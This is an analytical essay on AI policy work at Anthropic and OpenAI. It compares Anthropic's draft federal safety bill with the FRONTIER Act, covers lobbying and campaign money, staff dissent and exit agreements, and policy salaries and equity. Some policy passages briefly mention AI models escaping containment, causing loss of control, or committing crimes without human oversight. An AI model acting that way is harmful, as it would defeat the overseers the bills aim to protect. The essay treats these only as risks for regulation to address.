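| Source of harm | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
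| Role of the courts | Decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators | Review a final order, and overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful |
| Other federal bodies | Cannot suspend a model | Cannot restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, and neither can the President |
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence and must show independence from the industry |
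| Who pays evaluators | The developer may, if the payment does not depend on the result | The developer hires them; an explicit ban on result-based pay covers a separate annual audit |
| Evaluator's warning of imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Developer's report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
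| Later changes to the rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and reviews them yearly |
| State laws overridden | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, plus any state suspension of a model over catastrophic risk | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The practical difference is greatest in an emergency. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale could help an amateur release a dangerous virus. Under FRONTIER, the evaluator has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can issue a provisional order at once. If the danger is too close, the Secretary can do this without hearing the company first. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The company can demand a hearing before the department, but no court can lift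 the order during those 45 days unless the company raises a constitutional claim. The Secretary can follow it with a renewable final order lasting 90 days.

Under Anthropic's draft, the same warning would reach Commerce just as fast. The department would then have to build a case separate from the evaluator's and take it to a judge. The model would stay available until the judge ruled. According to Hashim, the judge would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

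Some criticism of Anthropic's draft applies equally to FRONTIER. 虎嗅网 calls the bar on action by other federal agencies the draft's harshest provision, but FRONTIER has a similar one that explicitly covers the President. The same article objects that no publicly known AI accident would have met the draft's damage threshold, but FRONTIER uses the same threshold. The objection is also weaker than it sounds, because both bills cover what a model might do, and an accident that did little damage could still reveal a risk of enormous damage.

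FRONTIER also makes concessions to industry. The Commerce Department can raise, but not lower, the size thresholds that decide which companies the law covers, and licensed evaluators are immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted more from the bill. FRONTIER is still clearly the stronger bill on licensing, emergency powers and letting the rules change as the technology does.

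### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Hashim argued that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. A state court can in principle order a company to withdraw a model today, and the draft would replace that power with a weak one for Commerce. With state laws gone and Commerce unable to write new standards, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. He also quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who said that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit, because companies choose and pay them.

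Hashim did find parts of the draft better than FRONTIER. The draft has good provisions on company security, and it covers models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly within days. He wrote that preemption should be narrow, even "scalpel-like", and that Anthropic would revise its language so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He said the damage threshold came from California law and should probably be revisited. He conceded less on the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a judge should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the government could never use the power.

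Cimino compared this with the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz answered that under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer, so it can stop the danger first and argue the case afterwards. A mistake with frontier AI might also be impossible to undo. He thinks the government already blocks models informally, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5, and that a formal power with quick review afterwards would be much better for everyone.

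On December 7, Amodei said that he had not read the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had gone too far by producing a complete document with overly broad preemption. He added that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would now join the lobbying himself. In October, by contrast, the company had said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) that the bill "represents the proposals" in its framework.

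If Amodei's account is right, he did not veto a stronger version, and the staff wrote language more favourable to the company than he wanted. They may have been guessing at what the company would like or what Congress would accept, or they may have drafted badly. The account is also a convenient one for a chief executive to give after weeks of criticism. The leaked text does not show which explanation is right, because it contains only what the team sent out. Somebody at Anthropic may have fought for licensed evaluators and lost, or perhaps nobody suggested them. A stubborn safety-minded employee may have secured the better provisions on containment, or those provisions may have been uncontroversial from the start.

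### Business, votes or conviction

Commercial interest explains the weakest clauses well. A company about to go public has an obvious problem if a Commerce Secretary could switch off its main product overnight, and one national set of reporting rules is cheaper to follow than several. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. 虎嗅网 adds that established companies could meet the rules most cheaply, while newcomers would have to pay a lot to enter the market. This argument is less convincing because the framework covers only companies that have large models and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, which is five companies by the article's own count.

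Cimino defended preemption partly as a way to win votes, writing that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not also restrain regulation. He has a point. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Even so, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the parent proposal to get out of committee. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour had all publicly opposed it.

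The need for votes does not explain why Anthropic's draft is weaker than FRONTIER. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as FRONTIER's sponsors, so members of both parties had already backed licensed evaluators and emergency orders. This doesn't prove FRONTIER could pass, since it was still in committee, but Anthropic could have started from its bipartisan text and asked for improvements. The company also makes unpopular requests. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals for federal regulation have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

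There is better evidence for sincere disagreement than the critics acknowledge. Anthropic tried in 2024 to keep a regulator from judging its precautions before any harm occurred, under a different president and in a state whose government had no quarrel with it. Its preference is therefore older than its fight with the Pentagon, although Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that a capricious administration had targeted. This history doesn't separate conviction from interest very well, because almost any company would rather face a judge than a regulator, whoever is in office. The provisions on containment and automated research are better evidence of sincerity, because they would bind Anthropic as tightly as anyone and FRONTIER's sponsors had not included them.

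The draft looks like the work of people who want the law to deal with catastrophic risk but also want their employer to be hard to shut down. When those aims conflicted, protecting the company from being shut down usually took priority.

### OpenAI's lobbying and its president's money

OpenAI's record fits the profit premise more closely. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke the rules. A month later TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which was far milder than licensing, arguing that such rules should be federal. In 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state rules.

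TIME got the European paper through a freedom of information request, so the evidence in this case is unusually solid. Many other stories about companies privately fighting rules they praise in public come from anonymous sources. Those stories are unconfirmed and shouldn't count for much in judging the misallocation argument, even when they fit it well.

Anthropic and OpenAI still held different positions in September 2026. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, a shared safety code for the leading companies, and cooperation between governments. Three days later, according to 虎嗅网, Altman shared a stage with him and said it was dangerous for companies to imply that they would slow down only if their rivals did. That could be a fair point about each company's own responsibility, but an executive who did not want to sign an agreement would also say it.

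Individual leaders have spent far more on elections than either company reports spending on federal lobbying in a quarter. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave it $25 million that year. The fund supports a national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's counterpart to SB 53.

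This was Brockman's money, not OpenAI's, and no policy team had to approve it. A safety-minded person on OpenAI's policy team could win every internal argument about a transparency bill and still see the company's president pay for a campaign against the legislator most likely to carry it. This limit on their influence is mostly missing from the misallocation argument.

Anthropic spent company money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman, co-founded that effort while he was president of ARI, the group that asked for changes to FRONTIER. His two roles connect an independent group in the debate to one that took an AI company's money, though that doesn't make ARI's criticism wrong.

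### What is left of the profit premise

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on some of the same investors, yet OpenAI's president and Anthropic itself have paid for opposing campaigns, so the need for profit does not dictate a single policy position. Anthropic may believe that regulation suits a company with a reputation for caution, in which case its spending is commercial too. But if any position can count as commercial, a company's commercial interest cannot be used to predict which position it will take.

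A narrower version is more plausible: a company will support rules up to the point where they would seriously threaten its business. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is no evidence against this because, as Anthropic wrote, the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The Massachusetts proposal that divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI is a harder case for the premise, since regular outside evaluations would mean real extra work. But the federal draft Anthropic was circulating the same year would probably have overridden such a rule, at least before the revision Cimino promised.

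From SB 1047 to the 2026 draft, Anthropic accepted reporting duties, outside testing, whistleblower protections, and lawsuits after a disaster, but resisted letting officials stop a model on their own judgement. A safety-minded person on its policy team can therefore hope to make the accepted rules stricter and better written. Someone who thinks the government must be able to halt a model before having to justify the decision would be working for a company that has so far argued against that power.

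## Freedom to speak and credibility with outsiders

If a member of Anthropic's policy team publicly disagreed with the company about emergency powers, it would help only if the company tolerated the dissent and officials believed it. A researcher who saw a safety test go wrong would make an excellent witness, but confidentiality rules may keep them from speaking. A lobbyist can warn senators about dangerous AI with the employer's approval, but the senators may take the warning for a sales pitch.

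### Why Brundage left OpenAI

Miles Brundage announced on October 23, 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He wrote that advising the executives and the board on AGI was essentially his dream job, and that he couldn't say which of his reasons for leaving mattered most.

One was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewers checked its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought it reasonable for companies to limit what their staff publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, but the limits had become too much for him. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, recalled a similar earlier dispute, in which Sam Altman berated Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

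Brundage also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased. He wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the money at stake, and that working at OpenAI affected how people heard him. This mattered most for his main message, that AI was improving very quickly and governments needed to act sooner. Such claims, he wrote, "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". OpenAI had no objection to the claim that AI was advancing fast, so his problem on this subject was credibility rather than permission to speak. He expected to lose some inside information by leaving, but thought public information was enough to make the case.

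Brundage's account is polite, and he thanked Altman and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, for comments on a draft. Others suspected it was incomplete. Meyer pointed out that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years while hiring senior political figures, and that his economics researchers were about to move to a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Obsolete's *End of an Era* linked the timing to OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit. It also suggested that he might have softened his criticism to avoid scaring other safety-minded people away from OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed any of this, though he criticized the company more sharply in public after he left.

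Brundage still advised people to work at OpenAI. He called a job there one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do, because with so little regulation, much depends on the judgement of the company's own staff. But he thought policy research, more often than technical safety work, was better done outside the company. He still thought OpenAI needed some people inside pushing for good policy positions. Brundage, who had held a policy job for years, was making a milder version of the distinction Leicht and Hermle draw between policy and technical jobs.

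His farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete reproduced, was about speaking up inside the company. Some had told him they would miss his willingness to raise concerns. He replied that people almost always overestimate the downsides of doing so, and that they had an obligation to do it even when it was hard. Executives expected criticism from him, so the downsides may well have been smaller for him than for his colleagues. Yet even he found it easier to raise a problem in a meeting than to publish a paper about it.

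### What he did next, and why Rosie Campbell followed

In 2025 Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that launched publicly in January 2026. Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute wants independent auditors to check frontier companies' safety claims, with access to information the companies don't publish. He and more than 30 co-authors published a plan that grades audits from Level 1, roughly the limited outside testing companies allow now, to Level 4, which would be thorough enough to support an international treaty. He also advises RAND and the research group Epoch AI, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*.

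His years at OpenAI help him make this case. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, he told Kahn (2026) he had learned there that companies "kind of write their own rules", with nobody forcing them to bring in outside experts. A campaigner who had never worked at a lab would have had to guess this, and a current OpenAI employee would probably have needed permission to tell a reporter.

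Leaving OpenAI clearly gave Brundage the right to publish without asking permission, but he hasn't cut all his ties with the industry. By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. Kahn reported that the donors included current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, and an AI insurance company that sees audits as useful to its business. No donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered free use of their models. When Brundage left OpenAI, the company had offered him funding and early access to models for his next project, and promised not to review what he published. He hesitated because accepting could make him less independent, or make him seem less independent.

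Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left OpenAI a few weeks after him. She had joined in 2021 to help set up safety rules for outside developers' use of the company's models, and later researched tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems might be sentient. She did not complain of censorship in her farewell message, and was glad that OpenAI had supported what she called neglected and "slightly weird" policy research. But with Brundage gone and his team broken up, she no longer saw a place for that work inside the company. She was also unsettled by some of the past year's changes and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture.

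On her account, OpenAI didn't have to reject any of her papers to end this line of research. A safety-minded person who negotiates generous publication terms could also lose their usefulness if a reorganisation leaves them with nothing to write about.

### Non-disparagement agreements

According to Obsolete, from at least 2019 until May 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, often most of their total pay. Those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former staff who said nothing against OpenAI were content or had signed a contract.

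Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that spring, and Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the practice in May. Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Piper then published company documents that contained the threat and had Altman's signature on them. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from the promise, unless the promise was mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

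Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company was removing them, that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Ending the agreements didn't make current employees feel safe speaking out. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking companies to give up such agreements and tolerate criticism about risk. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

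California's SB 53 now legally protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It does not protect a lobbyist who tells a journalist that the company has taken the wrong side on a bill.

### Carlsmith's terms at Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he took a job at Anthropic. He joined in November 2025, after almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. That is not a policy role, but he had written about AI risk in public for years and worried that a company job would restrict or distort what he said.

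Under the arrangement he described, Anthropic must approve public writing that is specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and that the communications team hasn't endorsed it. He said he would keep that team informally updated on the AI-related pieces he was planning. If he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

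He used this freedom in the same post, which he had shown to both employers' communications teams. He gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thought it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than Anthropic's policy team. A tobacco company would probably not approve an equivalent statement from a new recruit.

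Other employees have gone further on policy. Several people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Carlsmith hadn't signed, mostly because he was unsure about making public support a condition.

A company lobbyist probably couldn't get Carlsmith's terms. Carlsmith needs approval only for writing about his own work, but for someone in government relations, that covers nearly everything worth saying about AI legislation. Officials also need to know that a lobbyist's statements represent the company. Carlsmith's freedom doesn't extend to what Anthropic says in Washington. One reader replied to his post that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views, but that those views didn't appear to guide the company's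 lobbying.

Carlsmith expected some limits to remain. Colleagues can exert pressure even without a rule, he would learn things he had to keep secret, and readers would receive his work differently. He also didn't think he had a duty to speak out whenever he disagreed with the company, so anyone who judged Anthropic by what he left unsaid would often be misled.

### Staff who criticised OpenAI

The clearest case of an employee publicly criticising a frontier company's policy conduct is Joshua Achiam's criticism of OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI had used its legal fight with Elon Musk to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised the company, at least seven by NBC News's count, according to Futurism. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode as he and his wife sat down to dinner. It demanded his private communications about SB 53.

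Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported that Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon answered that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information, and that Encode had raised legitimate questions by supporting Musk in the case and not fully disclosing its funding. Encode denied that Musk funded it and refused to hand over documents.

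Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, responded that day to Calvin's posts. Writing in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said the subpoenas didn't seem great. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him with public material. He also thought there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53, and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

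OpenAI did not fire him. In early 2026 it moved his team's seven employees elsewhere and gave him the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He left that July after almost nine years and told staff that no single incident was behind his departure, according to a Wired report relayed in AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Nothing public shows that OpenAI punished him for the criticism or withdrew a subpoena because of it. He was also senior and well known, so his case offers little reassurance to a junior policy analyst.

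Collective pressure inside OpenAI has had a clearer result. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, half of what they had promised. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that he told staff he had no plans to give the rest because it had become "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal Slack messages and credited employees with the decision. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, cited an "intense backlash" more generally. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI workers' political donations were already aligned with those of their main competitor.

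So Brockman's employees had some influence over his private giving, though the super PAC kept the first $25 million. It also took a large part of the workforce to sway him, and most of those people don't work in policy.

Days later, three former members of OpenAI's safety team published a letter saying that their recent firing had made their colleagues afraid to speak. None held a policy job. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI accused the three of a pattern of misconduct in handling sensitive information. OpenAI did not link the firings to the break-in or to METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to investigate.

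Korbak, METR's technical contact, said the company had told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. All three denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

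OpenAI hasn't published specific reasons for the firings, so outsiders can't know whose account is right. Even if the firings were justified, they could discourage other staff from talking to outsiders, because colleagues who don't know what the offence was can't tell which conversations are safe. Company policy staff depend on such conversations at least as much as technical staff do.

### Research that a company may prefer not to publish

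The economists from Brundage's team reportedly ran into trouble after he left. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* excerpts a Wired report in which four anonymous people said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. In a parting message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm. He declined to comment to Wired and, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, now works at METR.

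According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, Kwon thought OpenAI should act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. The company also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. A version of this position is reasonable, since a company whose product may eliminate jobs arguably ought to do something about it as well as publish forecasts. But the chief economist, Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who also oversaw the company's lobbying.

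The evidence for suppression is anonymous and second-hand, and nobody has produced a paper that OpenAI blocked. The suspicion alone does damage, though, because even an honest economist there would lose credibility. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That number may be accurate, but a reader who suspects that OpenAI holds back its gloomier results will still wonder what else the team found, however careful the published study is.

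### How experts treat work with industry ties

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how officials judge AI policy advice from company staff. The best evidence comes from medicine. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists short summaries of trials of three hypothetical drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health, or named no funder.

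The physicians could tell rigorous trials from sloppy ones, and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. They also marked trials down for industry funding. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about a third lower than when the summary named no funder, and about half what they were when it named the NIH. The penalty was similar for rigorous and sloppy trials.

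An earlier experiment is closer to the position of an AI company employee. For *Does Declaration of Competing Interests Affect Readers' Perceptions?* (2002), Samena Chaudhry and colleagues sent 300 readers of the medical journal BMJ one of two versions of a short paper about shingles. The versions differed only in the authors' declared interests. In one, the authors declared that they worked for a fictitious company and might hold stock options in it. Readers of that version found the study less important, less valid and less believable.

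These results support Brundage's complaint, but they don't carry over neatly to lobbying. The physicians were reading strangers' work and could judge the methods, whereas a congressional aide may have known a lobbyist for years and may have no independent way to check a claim about a model. Leicht and Hermle fear the opposite problem, that safety advocates in company jobs win *too much* trust. Both could happen, with former colleagues in the safety community believing an insider too readily and everyone else dismissing them as a salesman. Someone considering the job would lose influence with outsiders who discount what they say, and with those who don't, the company would benefit from a reputation it didn't earn.

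In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 59% of American adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Similar shares, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts, doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively, so moving to a federal agency wouldn't automatically make someone more trusted. Gallup found in 2025 that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to carry out AI safety tests, which is encouraging for institutes like AVERI. Both polls asked about institutions, not individual advisers, and neither covered legislators.

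### Warnings that go against the speaker's interest

Industry employees may be more believable than anyone else when they say something that could cost them money. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested the general idea in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Subjects read arguments about how much power prosecutors should have, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for giving prosecutors less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for giving them more.

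Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why this is sensible. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a company employee then warns that it is. If the official believes the employee would give this warning 40% of the time when a model is dangerous, but only 5% of the time when it isn't, because a false alarm would hurt the employee's career and savings, the probability rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.035), or about 77%. If the official instead thinks that AI companies like to make their products sound powerful, and that the employee would give the warning 40% of the time either way, the probability stays at 30%.

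Brundage's problem with hype arose because a general warning that AI is advancing fast or could be catastrophic doesn't clearly go against a company's interest. Investors can also take it as a sign that the technology is important, and plenty of people dismiss even extinction warnings as marketing. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement is very hard to explain as publicity for OpenAI, because by his own account he risked shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He kept the shares, but he didn't know that he would when he refused.

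Statements from someone in a company policy job would carry this extra weight if they were specific, for example that a particular safeguard failed, or that Congress should give the Commerce Secretary the emergency power the person's employer is lobbying against. Communications teams are least likely to approve such statements. Employees can make them more easily in internal meetings, where colleagues have an obvious reason to take someone seriously who holds the same shares as they do and still argues for a delay. People who have just resigned are usually best placed to make them in public.

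## Pay, equity and career prospects

Policy staff at a frontier AI company would lose more by quitting in protest than most other people in AI governance, because they would give up a high salary and any unvested shares. The pay and shares also help draw people into these jobs, as do the contacts, the inside knowledge and the shortage of stable work elsewhere.

### Salaries

California and the District of Columbia require employers to state a salary range in job advertisements, so base pay at AI companies is easy to find. Neither law covers equity, and the companies' advertisements mention it without giving an amount.

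Anthropic's *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory* offers $265,000 to $295,000 to someone who will look after the company's policy positions and get colleagues to agree on disputed ones. Another Anthropic job, which involves managing policy projects, pays $230,000. OpenAI's ranges start lower. Its *US External Affairs Associate, Global Affairs* covers relations with civil rights groups and other outside organisations, and has the same range as its *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026). The range in its *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026) is much wider.

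| Employer | Job or grade | Yearly salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Adviser on policy positions | $265,000–$295,000 |
| Anthropic | Policy projects | $230,000 |
| Anthropic, Paris | Policy in France and southern Europe | €215,000–€255,000 |
| OpenAI | External affairs associate or public policy manager | $171,000–$280,000 |
| OpenAI | Adviser on national security policy | $136,800–$325,000 |
| US federal agencies | Grades 13 to 15, Washington area, 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 |
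| UK civil service | Grades 6 and 7 | Around £60,000 |
| Washington think tanks and advocacy groups | Analysts and fellows | Very roughly $70,000–$150,000 |

The federal figures come from the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar civil servants, and a 1% rise for 2026 barely changed them. Grade 13 is typical for an experienced analyst, and grade 15 is the top of the scale. The lowest salary Anthropic offers for its policy adviser job is over a third higher than the highest grade 15 salary. OpenAI's ranges overlap with federal pay, though, so someone leaving a senior government job might take a pay cut if hired near the bottom of them.

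Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised packages of up to £145,000 for technical staff, but its policy staff are on ordinary civil service grades. Google DeepMind's policy pay is harder to compare because the company is headquartered in London, where employers don't have to publish salaries.

Pay at research institutes and advocacy groups varies most. American nonprofits must report the pay of their officers and highest-paid employees in a yearly tax filing, but these filings don't show what an analyst earns. The fifth-highest-paid employee in the filing of Open Philanthropy's nonprofit arm earned about $184,000 in 2023. However, Open Philanthropy is a funder, not an advocacy group, and it also employed many people through a company that doesn't file such a return. Some new institutes can probably pay much more. The fundraising target of AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, is about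 $464,000 per employee per year, although that also has to cover all its other costs.

### How shares raise the cost of leaving

The salary gap is only part of the difference, because a company can also pay its staff in shares. It normally promises a new employee a certain number of shares, called a grant, which the employee earns gradually by staying, a process called vesting. At many technology companies this takes four years, and nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter of the grant does. Someone who resigns keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. 80,000 Hours points out in its review that this rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some find they don't leave as soon as they think they should. This effect is usually called "golden handcuffs".

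Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The average is a poor guide to what a recent policy hire owns, because much of the total presumably belongs to people who joined when the company was tiny.

Suppose an adviser joined Anthropic at the start of November 2025 on $280,000 a year, with a grant of 10,000 shares at $20 each. The share price is based roughly on Anthropic's valuation of about $350 billion that month, but the size of the grant is a guess. The shares vest over four years, a quarter of them after the first year.

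A year later the adviser has 2,500 vested shares and 7,500 unvested ones. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on November 18, 2026. At that price the unvested shares are worth $622,500. If the adviser now leaves for an advocacy group that pays $130,000, they lose those shares and $450,000 in salary over three years, a total of nearly $1.1 million before tax. Had the share price stayed at $20, leaving would have cost $600,000. The whole difference comes from investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic, since neither job has changed.

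The stake can also shrink quickly. Canelakes reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later. The adviser's unvested shares would have lost about $71,000 over those two days, more than half a year's pay at the advocacy group.

### Before and after a public offering

At a private company, even vested shares can be hard to turn into money. Employees usually have to wait until the company lets investors buy from them. Many start-ups also grant equity on terms that leave employees worse off if they quit early. Employees with stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, often have only about three months after resigning to use them. They may have to pay for the shares, and perhaps pay tax as well, while unable to sell any. Other grants pay out only if the company goes public or is acquired. An approaching public offering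 is therefore a strong reason to stay a little longer.

Once a company is listed, its shares have a price every day, but staff usually can't sell them all at once. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. In the example, that would be 250 vested shares, worth $20,750 at the offer price. According to Canelakes, most holders face a lock-up, which bans them from selling for up to 180 days. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes a staged release, with some shares becoming available in December and more through the winter and after each set of financial results.

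Former employees could sell on the first day, according to MarketWatch, so people don't have to stay at Anthropic to benefit from vested shares. For policy staff who have doubts about the company, the offering makes leaving before all their shares vest a larger and more certain loss. But by the middle of 2027, it should also give those who have been there for several years enough cash to live on a nonprofit salary or no salary.

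Equity is less attractive to people who join now. They get shares at the market price, and a company already worth about $1.5 trillion is much less likely to quadruple in value than one worth $350 billion was. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, which is about technical researchers, reports that some wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible offering. It cites a source familiar with the matter who said Amodei worried about recruits coming for the money instead of the mission.

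Companies can make it easier for employees to leave by changing how their equity vests. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had ended the waiting period before new employees' shares start to vest. A policy researcher who takes a job there and hates it can now leave within months and still keep some shares. OpenAI made the change to compete for staff, but it also helps dissenters.

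### Matched donations

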